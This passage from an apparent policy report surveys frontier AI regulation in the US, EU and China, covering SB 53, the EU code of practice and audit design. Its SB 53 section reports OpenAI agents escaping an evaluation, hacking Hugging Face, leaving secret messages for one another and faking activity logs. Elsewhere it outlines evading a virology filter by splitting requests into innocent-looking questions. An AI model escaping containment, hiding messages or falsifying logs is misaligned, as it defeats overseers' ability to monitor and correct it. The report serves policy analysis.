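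The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the most important recent example. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

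- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
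- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord gave no dates. CNA (2026) reported that members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on December 3, 2026, to set some, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI. The companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. They said only that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance.

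Companies face no penalty for missing these dates. The National Law Review notes that the accord is not legally binding and does not name a federal agency to supervise compliance or set up government certification. The accord also does not define who counts as an independent auditor or require anyone to publish the results. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that it does not specify a common auditor or a single testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

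In the invented game, an excellent auditor would raise the chance of detection from 25 percent to nearly 100, but with no fine, a company would still gain 30 by cheating. The accord can change a company's choice only if exposure makes it lose something else, such as customers, staff or political goodwill. But the auditor's report goes to the company's own directors.

The accord may still do some good. A safeguard sometimes stays weak because nobody in charge knows about the problem, and directors who have read an auditor's warning will find it harder to ignore. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a significant positive step" and said it should give people more confidence in what each lab is building.

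The accord does less to reassure the companies about one another. Brundage argues that suspicion between competitors is already leading them to cut corners. Published audit results would reduce this suspicion, but under the accord a company's rivals may never learn what its auditor found. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Gan points out that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, because competition law limits what rivals can agree to. US officials judge joint work on standards case by case, weighing its benefits against any harm to competition.

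### Could a broken promise be illegal?

An existing law might supply the penalty that the accord lacks. Londono suggested that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on deceptive business practices, could act against broken promises. According to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material to the consumer's decision.

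The argument is strongest when a company makes a false statement about the present. Suppose a company tells customers that an independent auditor checks its safeguards when it has never hired one. A clinic that chose the company's model partly because of the claimed audit could say that the statement misled it and affected its decision.

Suppose the company does hire an auditor, who reports that the virology filter is weak, and the company releases the model anyway. Under the accord, the company should ensure that problems are fixed, but it could reply that it had made a reasonable repair or was working on one. It could also point out that the clinic did not buy the model for its virology filter. The argument is weaker still against a company that sincerely joined the accord and later announced that it was leaving, because customers would then know the accord no longer applied to it.

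The FTC may also be reluctant to bring such cases. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, partly because the order unduly burdened AI innovation. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the FTC to review its investigations and orders for such burdens. The FTC still pursues companies that make false statements about what their AI products can do, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. A false claim about an audit resembles those cases more than Rytr's, but the FTC's draft policy of July 2026 concerns companies that secretly distort their models' answers, not companies that break safety pledges.

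A company could also be liable without having made a promise. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that consumer-protection law makes companies responsible for what their autonomous AI agents do. This liability could matter after an incident, but it would not require a company to have any particular safeguard beforehand.

Relying on the deception rule also rewards vagueness. The FTC can enforce a company's promise to run a specific test by a specific date, but it can do little with a rival's promise to be responsible, and a company that promises nothing faces even less risk of enforcement. A law requiring the test would apply to all three.

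### Why companies ask for common rules

In the invented game, a company that wants to keep its safeguard has good reason to ask for a fine that would apply to itself. The fine would make its rival keep the safeguard too, and each company would earn 60 instead of 40. Several companies made requests of this kind in 2026.

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

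Anthropic has an interest in a common rule, which would bind the competitors it cited when it withdrew its promise to pause. Its safety framework had also scored highest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues examined in 2025, so a rule based on such frameworks might require fewer changes at Anthropic than at other companies.

When OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules that same month, it had already paused training and delayed research as a precaution. A common rule would slow its rivals in similar ways. OpenAI also had a damaged reputation to repair after its models broke into Hugging Face.

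A national law would give OpenAI a further advantage. In June, the company published a federal blueprint that proposed what it called "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into a federal framework (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A company that already has to obey California's law gives up little when the same duties become national, and it gains if one federal rule replaces a different rule in each state.

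According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing frontier development, a more modest request than a binding limit. Nobody could enforce such a limit without a way to check whether other developers have slowed down, so the tools have to come first. The letter does not commit the signatories' employers to anything.

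These interests do not show that the companies are wrong. A company might ask Congress for mandatory standards because it sincerely wants to be careful or, as critics of such rules suspect, because it wants to burden its smaller competitors. The details of its proposal are better evidence of its purpose than the request itself. A careful company should be willing to accept fines large enough to hurt it, inspectors it did not choose and standards its current models might fail. A company seeking protection from competition would prefer requirements it already meets and a newcomer would find expensive.

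### Developers outside the rule

No rule described as industry-wide covers everyone who can build or run a powerful model. Suppose the fine in the invented game applies to only one of the two companies. The other company drops its safeguard and earns 90. The regulated company keeps its safeguard because the fine is too high to risk, and it earns 20 instead of the 40 it would have earned without any rule. The public gets one safer model, but the regulated company has a financial reason to lobby against the law.

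A smaller firm may be exempt because its models fall below the legal threshold. Thresholds spare small firms the cost of compliance, and a weaker model usually needs fewer safeguards. But when training gets cheaper, a firm under a computing or cost threshold can build a model as capable as last year's frontier models. A threshold based on measured capability would cover that model, but only after someone had tested it.

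Small developers can also have trouble finding out what the rules are, and they can't follow a standard they aren't allowed to read. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House discussed the regulation of frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies in August 2026. Smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy.

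Open-weight models raise a different problem because anyone with suitable computers can run a copy of the published weights. A law can require the developer to test the model and train it to refuse dangerous requests before publication. After that, users can run it without the developer's filter or retrain it to stop refusing, and no authority can recall the copies. Whoever checks the model's safeguards therefore has to do so before release, and has to assume that some users will remove any they can.

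Openness might also weaken the race. Gan shows that if every lab published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. In practice, labs publish late and leave much out, and publishing also helps foreign rivals. Gan's model covers the danger that developers lose control of their AI, but not the added risk that people will misuse the published knowledge.

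Foreign developers are the hardest to include. All six signatories of the White House accord are American. A US law can set conditions for a foreign company that sells to American customers, but it can't control what that company trains at home or offers in other countries. How much this matters, including in the rivalry with China, depends partly on how good the foreign models are. If they are a year behind, or if American hospitals and banks refuse to buy them, the regulated companies keep most of the 60 they would earn if the rule covered every company. If the foreign models are nearly as good and cost less, the regulated companies' profits fall toward 20, and the pressure to weaken the rule grows.

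## What do governments require now, and how do they intervene?

As of December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States requires developers to get official approval before releasing a frontier model. China requires approval for many AI services offered to the public, but its officials test mainly for forbidden content rather than dangerous capabilities. The US federal government has only a voluntary testing program, although in June 2026 it used export controls to shut down one company's models for nineteen days.

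*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) examined public information on 24 countries. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at testing models and verifying companies' claims. Fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven countries, had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

The table sets out four of the main laws. The thresholds count the arithmetic operations that go into training a model.

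| Law | Whom it covers | Dates | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates | Duties since August 2, 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
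| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | Public services that could influence opinion or mobilize people; no computing threshold | In force since August 15, 2023 | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |

Illinois has enacted a fourth Western law, SB 315, which resembles California's but adds an outside audit.

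### Europe can withdraw a model after release

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes this risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of a model reaching that level, but can argue that the model is an exception.

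Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, including with deliberate attacks, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The law leaves the developer a good deal of room to decide what is adequate. The article doesn't specify, for example, how often a virology filter may fail. A voluntary code of practice adds detail.

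The Commission's AI Office checks compliance. It can demand documents and, if those are insufficient, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also investigate after a warning from the law's panel of independent scientists. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although these are formally requests, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one.

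The EU can therefore block a model, but companies don't need its approval before release. The company with the weak virology filter could release its model in Europe whenever it chose. The Commission could later argue that several thousand plainly worded requests did not adequately test the filter, and ask the company to withdraw the model until the filter was fixed. The company would have a right to be heard first, and it could challenge any fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

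The incident reports may also matter outside Europe. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries that agree to protect it. US officials could therefore learn about an incident that no American law required the developer to report.

### California makes a company's own framework binding

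California's Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) to deal with catastrophic risk, which it defined narrowly as the risk that an AI model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

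In California, large AI developers write their own safety standards. Each must publish a safety framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

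SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer promises in its framework to test whether users can get help with a weapons project by splitting it into innocent-looking questions, and then skips the test, the state can sue. If it promises only "appropriate testing", a test using several thousand plainly worded requests would probably be enough. The law therefore gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, as does the rule against deceptive business practices.

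A company can also change the commitments in its framework. Under SB 53, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law doesn't prohibit a weaker version or give any official the authority to reject the justification.

By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It can black out trade secrets and material whose publication would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

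No state agency routinely tests the models or examines the safeguards behind these documents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The whistleblower provisions are fairly strong, but they only help when someone inside the company has noticed a problem. A developer can't punish an employee who works on these risks for reporting a violation to the Attorney General, and a large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

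SB 53 gives nobody the authority to stop a release. Only the Attorney General can seek its penalties, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is small for the large developers it covers. If a company has a one-in-four chance of paying the maximum for a single violation, the expected cost is $250,000. Even the smallest large developer takes in more than $40 million a month, so releasing a model a month early could easily be worth more than $250,000. Bad publicity or a lawsuit from somebody the model harmed may well deter a Californian company more than the penalty does. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million.

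### New York adds a regulator and Illinois an auditor

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill would have imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that brought the law close to California's. The two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

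The main difference is who administers the law. New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the office will have the authority to make rules. It could use those rules to specify in more detail what a company must disclose, without waiting for the legislature. How far it can go toward setting standards for the safeguards themselves will depend on how the office, and eventually the courts, interpret the law. Davis Polk, another law firm, explains that both the office and the state's Attorney General can enforce duties against large developers.

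Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, whereas California and New York mostly leave companies to check themselves. Two California laws on AI auditors, signed in September 2026, do not require developers to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A critical audit in Illinois might embarrass a company or lead to enforcement, but the company would not need a favorable one before releasing its model.

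The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends this general approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. California's experience supports part of that argument, since the state would have struggled to write a good containment standard in 2025. But that experience also shows how easily a law can miss the information it was supposed to collect.

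### SB 53's first year

The first public dispute over SB 53 came in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it believed it was complying, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, as Fortune (2026) reported. An outsider can't easily settle such a dispute. The Attorney General would have to prove that a company had broken its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks promise only to "consider" the most costly steps.

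In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to another suitable authority within 24 hours. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

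California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a reportable incident, and three of its four categories require actual harm. If someone steals the weights of a model that can design pathogens, the theft is not reportable until it leads to death or bodily injury. Loss of control over a model is also reportable only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The third category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, with a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

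The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". When Arnold and Llerena applied this to the Hugging Face hack in July, they thought the evaluation was probably not designed to elicit deception, since it was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. They were less sure the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, because the hack had injured nobody and cost little.

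In late August, after the hearing, METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. This greatly strengthens the claim of deception. It also somewhat supports the claim of increased risk, because agents that falsify records are harder to stop. A company could still argue that the link to mass casualties is remote.

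The Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow definition, saying that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. A small state office could lose a serious warning among hundreds of trivial ones. But under this definition, a company has no duty to report an incident until officials know how dangerous it was. Arnold and Llerena would instead have companies report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that expose security failures. They would keep the reports simple and reserve more demanding disclosures for the worst cases.

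California might not have learned much from a report in any case. The state requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The report would not have had to cover how strong the failed containment was, how long OpenAI took to notice or whether there had been earlier warnings.

The public learned some of this because OpenAI disclosed the hack and let in outside investigators from the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI limited their work to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. They could therefore describe the agents' behavior in detail but could not say whether the company had ignored a warning.

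Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut models down. An auditor might have found the weakness in OpenAI's containment, but only if the audit included internal tests and the auditor thought to look for a flaw nobody had yet discovered. Wiener is also defending his own bill while running for Congress. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve.

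OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047. In August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack. Because there was no duty to report the hack, the investigation had to wait until somebody chose to disclose it.

It is hard to say how well companies have followed the rest of the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee responsible for it, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The internal risk summaries are exempt from public-records requests, which protects sensitive details but prevents outsiders from judging the summaries' quality. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed,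 with the companies' names removed. If events like the July hack fall outside the definition, the report may cover very few incidents.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report by Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, gives the most sympathetic assessment of SB 53. It presents the law as a way to produce evidence before governments commit to stricter rules. The law trusts companies to design their own safeguards and lets public bodies verify their claims. The report argues that California still needs to get enough information about serious incidents, build up the organizations that can evaluate models, and settle basic matters such as how detailed the frameworks should be. One of its authors has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which helps administer the law, and another to Anthropic, which is subject to it.

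By that standard, oversight in the first year relied much more on trust than on verification. SB 53 has made companies' promises enforceable in principle, but as of November 2026 the best evidence about the year's most serious incident had come from voluntary disclosure.

### China approves public services

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if their services could shape public opinion or mobilize people. Most general chatbots fall into this category.

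China's "filing" requirement works as approval in practice. A provider submits its assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Officials can test the service themselves, and the provider normally can't open it to the public until the national office accepts the filing. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, so the requirement still allowed many releases.

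China's tests are more specific than anything in the European or American laws. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document listing 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert the state. The other four are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate answers where reliability matters, as in medicine. A national standard has since replaced the document.

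The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 of them at random. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. The last limit prevents a model from passing by refusing almost everything.

But a model could pass all of these tests with the weak virology filter, because none of the 31 risks specifically covers help with building a biological weapon. The questions also come one at a time, and the filter fails against a long series. China therefore requires approval before release and sets a numerical standard, but mostly for different risks from those that concern Western frontier developers and their critics. The requirement also applies only to services offered to the public. A Chinese developer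 can train a model and use it internally without filing, so the Interim Measures would not have covered an escape like the one at OpenAI.

### A secret test that companies may decline

In the United States, federal policy on frontier models rests mainly on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order gave several departments until August 1 to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and to set the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify.

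The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a company can ask the government whether a model qualifies and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The company and the government choose these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. A company can decline the test, and a company that takes it can release its model without passing. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so the imagined virology model would not count as a covered frontier model if it were poor at hacking, however much it helped a weapon-maker.

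The NSA sets the threshold and decides who has crossed it. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* criticized this arrangement because no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposed that federally funded research centers, which already do classified work and don't depend on developers for money, should assess the models first. It also objected that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, although partners get early access to the most advanced models.

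There are good reasons to keep some of the test secret, since a published set of hacking tasks could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. These reasons apply less to the threshold, and hardly at all to the criteria for choosing partners. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify, and that the public would not get the chance to comment on the standard that it usually gets when a federal agency makes rules.

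In late July, the White House's framework for reviewing frontier models was reportedly close to completion, but it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it would truly be voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). The White House kept its August talks with the largest companies private, so outsiders know the framework mostly from the June order. They can't tell how many companies have submitted models or what happens if a model does poorly in the review.

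Ropes & Gray also thought a voluntary program might become mandatory in practice. If most developers take part, a company that stays out may face informal pressure and reputational damage. By the time the framework was due, companies had a stronger reason to take part, because the government had already shut down one developer's models.

### Nineteen days in June

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration issued an export-control directive against Anthropic that cut off access to the company's frontier models. It lifted the directive on June 30.

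Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, normally things like weapons parts and advanced chips. They don't provide a standard for judging whether an AI model is safe, or a procedure for testing its safeguards. The directive therefore gave the government a way to block without publishing a safety standard or saying who had checked that it was met.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the administration acted "with little to no justification" and could do so again. As Cato describes it, the executive can take a model off the market without an AI-specific statute, a defined threshold or published reasons. The company can't easily challenge the decision in court because there are no set criteria it could accuse officials of misapplying. Dean Ball had made a similar complaint in June.

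The executive order does little to prevent this. Section 3(c) states that the order's section on frontier models does not authorize licensing, but it does not stop officials from using their powers under other laws. A later section preserves those powers and adds that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. Anthropic could not have won in court simply by citing the promise that testing was voluntary.

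Cato's claim that a company cannot appeal is slightly too strong, because a company could still argue in court that the government had violated the Constitution, for example by punishing it for its opinions. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for court review of federal agencies, so a company could not rely on the usual argument that an agency had acted arbitrarily, and even a successful lawsuit might take longer than nineteen days.

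Officially, the government works with companies voluntarily and refuses to burden them with excessive regulation. But according to Cato, Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on advanced AI, said that the government would probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate", and that it has many other tools. This account comes from a critic, but if it is accurate, keeping a model on the market depends on cooperating with officials, not on reaching a particular level of safety. Even a company with excellent safeguards could fail to meet that condition.

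There is still a case for some kind of emergency power. Models that can carry out advanced cyberattacks now exist, Congress has not passed a law that deals with them, and officials who learned of an immediate danger could not wait months for one. A government can hold such a power and also write down its limits, as the EU has done. The Commission needs serious and substantiated concern from an evaluation before it can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk, and it must hear the developer first. These protections take time, which could matter a great deal if a model were already helping someone attack a hospital.

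Cato's deeper worry is that the American government could also use its power to restrict speech. Much of what people do with AI is speech, which the First Amendment protects, and no statute limits the government to cases such as weapons or hacking. A president who thought a company's model was "too woke" could call it dangerous and remove it, and without published reasons neither the company nor the public could readily tell whether the danger was real.

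## Who should write the standard, and what should it say?

With a written standard, Anthropic would have known in June 2026 what the government could demand of it, and a court would have had a basis for judging the shutdown. How such a standard is phrased determines what its writer needs to know.

### Three ways to regulate a filter

A rule for the imagined company's virology filter could prescribe a method:

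> Before release, the developer shall test the filter on at least 5,000 requests for help with biological weapons, written by people with doctoral training in virology.

An inspector can easily check whether the company has done this. But the weak filter complies, because all 5,000 requests can be plainly worded and sent one at a time. The clause does not even require the filter to do well on them. Its author could add long strings of innocent-looking questions to the test, but only after learning of that trick, and attackers would then look for another.

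A rule could instead set a measured result:

> The filter shall block at least 99 percent of the dangerous requests in the regulator's test, and no more than 2 percent of the legitimate ones.

The company can now use whatever technique works. But suppose the test contains 9,950 plain requests and 50 strings of questions. A filter that blocks every plain request and misses every string scores 99.5 percent and passes. A separate limit for each kind of attack would fix this, but a 1 percent limit may still be too high. If every attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. How much that matters depends on how soon the company closes the user's account, which the clause doesn't cover.

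A third option is to require a safety case:

> The developer shall show with evidence that its safeguards prevent a person with basic laboratory training from getting meaningful help with a biological weapon, and shall address every way it knows of to evade those safeguards.

This clause covers the filter, the monitoring and the account closures. A company that knows about the strings of questions has to address them. It might argue that its monitoring would catch anyone who tried them, and cite a trial in which ten employees behaved as suspiciously as they could. The document would then address everything the clause mentions but prove very little. A company could also avoid looking for new methods of evasion, since it has to address only those it knows about. What the clause requires in practice depends heavily on how demanding the reviewer is, so a safety-case rule leaves the reviewer to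 set part of the standard.

The three kinds of clause work better together. Measured minimums can deal with known attacks, a prescribed search by outsiders can look for new ones, and a safety case can set out why the remaining risk is tolerable. Existing laws rarely go this far. CSIS found four measures in most legislation, all of which a company can do badly: a safety framework, its publication, a risk assessment and steps to reduce the risk.

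### The possible authors

| Author | Speed | Expertise | Independence from companies | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Often years | Little of its own | Companies can lobby it but don't control it | Voters can replace its members |
| Government agency | Months or years for a binding rule | Can use secret intelligence, but struggles to match company salaries | Fairly strong, unless staff expect to work in the industry later | Elected officials and courts |
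| Formal standards body | Usually years | Strong on risk management, weaker on frontier models | Depends on who can afford to take part | Mostly to its members |
| Industry group | Weeks or months | Closest to the models | Weak | To the companies that fund it |
| Licensed private bodies | Potentially fast | Can hire specialists | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Government can withdraw their licenses |

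A legislature has the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, but is badly suited to deciding how a filter should perform. Senator John Hickenlooper complained in November 2026 that Congress had made too little progress in the three years since Democrats formed a working group on AI, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. California's legislature acted faster, but its law's definition of a reportable incident did not cover the Hugging Face hack, and only another law can change that definition.

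An agency can revise a test without waiting for a new law, and it can use classified information that private testers can't see. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government reviews, argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to do the work, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. CAISI is an obvious candidate to write the standard in the United States, but Congress would have to give it the authority to bind developers. An agency under the president's control may also apply its standard more leniently to companies the president favors, which is a reason to publish the standard and let courts review its decisions.

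Formal standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), bring together experts from many countries and work by consensus. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies' safety frameworks with international standards on risk management. The standards were better at making an organization justify its thresholds and connect test results to the likelihood and severity of harm. But they were abstract, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years, so one published when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would not be due for review until November 2027. Many technical standards are also behind paywalls and, as Brundage notes, few people read them.

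A standards body can work faster. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published versions of its AI safety framework in 2024, 2025 and September 2026. The third, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), includes an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents and warns in its preface that AI may come to improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. However, TC260 prepared it under the guidance of China's internet regulator, and an international committee that needs rival governments to agree would probably take longer.

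The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the scale covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Each jailbreak is scored from zero to three on how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the technique applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. These scores produce an overall rating from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on it in the meantime.

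The scale would help companies decide which flaw to fix first, but it would make a poor legal standard on its own. The most important score, capability gain, measures what a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have. If a careless company releases a powerful hacking model, a jailbreak of a competitor's model will score lower than it would have before the release. A legal limit based on this score would therefore become easier to meet as dangerous tools spread. Stelling and colleagues raised the same concern about companies measuring their risk relative to their competitors.

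Government can also share the work with industry. The body Demis Hassabis proposed is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rule changes. A similar body for AI could draft detailed standards quickly, and officials could reject weak drafts, though they would still need enough expertise to recognize them.

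### How Europe wrote its code

The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which supplies the detail missing from the AI Act. They began in September 2024 and took comments from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil-society groups. The developers also had separate workshops with the experts, which campaigners criticized as privileged access. The experts published the final version on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the law's deadline.

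The code's safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Developers that sign it must write a safety framework, define measurable levels of risk, explain why they consider a given level acceptable, and send the AI Office a report on each model. The code therefore comes closest to requiring a safety case. Each developer proposes its own thresholds, which the AI Office can challenge, so the code does not set one failure rate for every company's virology filter.

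Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply to every covered developer. The Commission and the member states' AI Board accepted the code as adequate in August 2025, so a company that has signed can use it to show compliance. A company that refuses, as Meta did, has to show compliance another way. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

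Under the AI Act, developers can use codes of practice to show compliance until harmonized standards for their models exist. A harmonized standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, would have a stronger effect. A developer that followed one would be legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers unless the Commission showed otherwise. The European committees working on AI standards focused first on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and medical devices, and missed their original deadline of April 2025.

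The code took about nine months to write, which is fast for a formal standard, and the result is usable. Its usefulness depends on the reviewer, as with any safety case. METR (2025) published a template for a safety framework, based mainly on the code's safety chapter, and warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels. This suggests that a company could copy much of the expected language without making its models safe enough. It does not prove that the code is too weak, because METR also said the template might not fully comply with the code.

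### Regulatory markets and California

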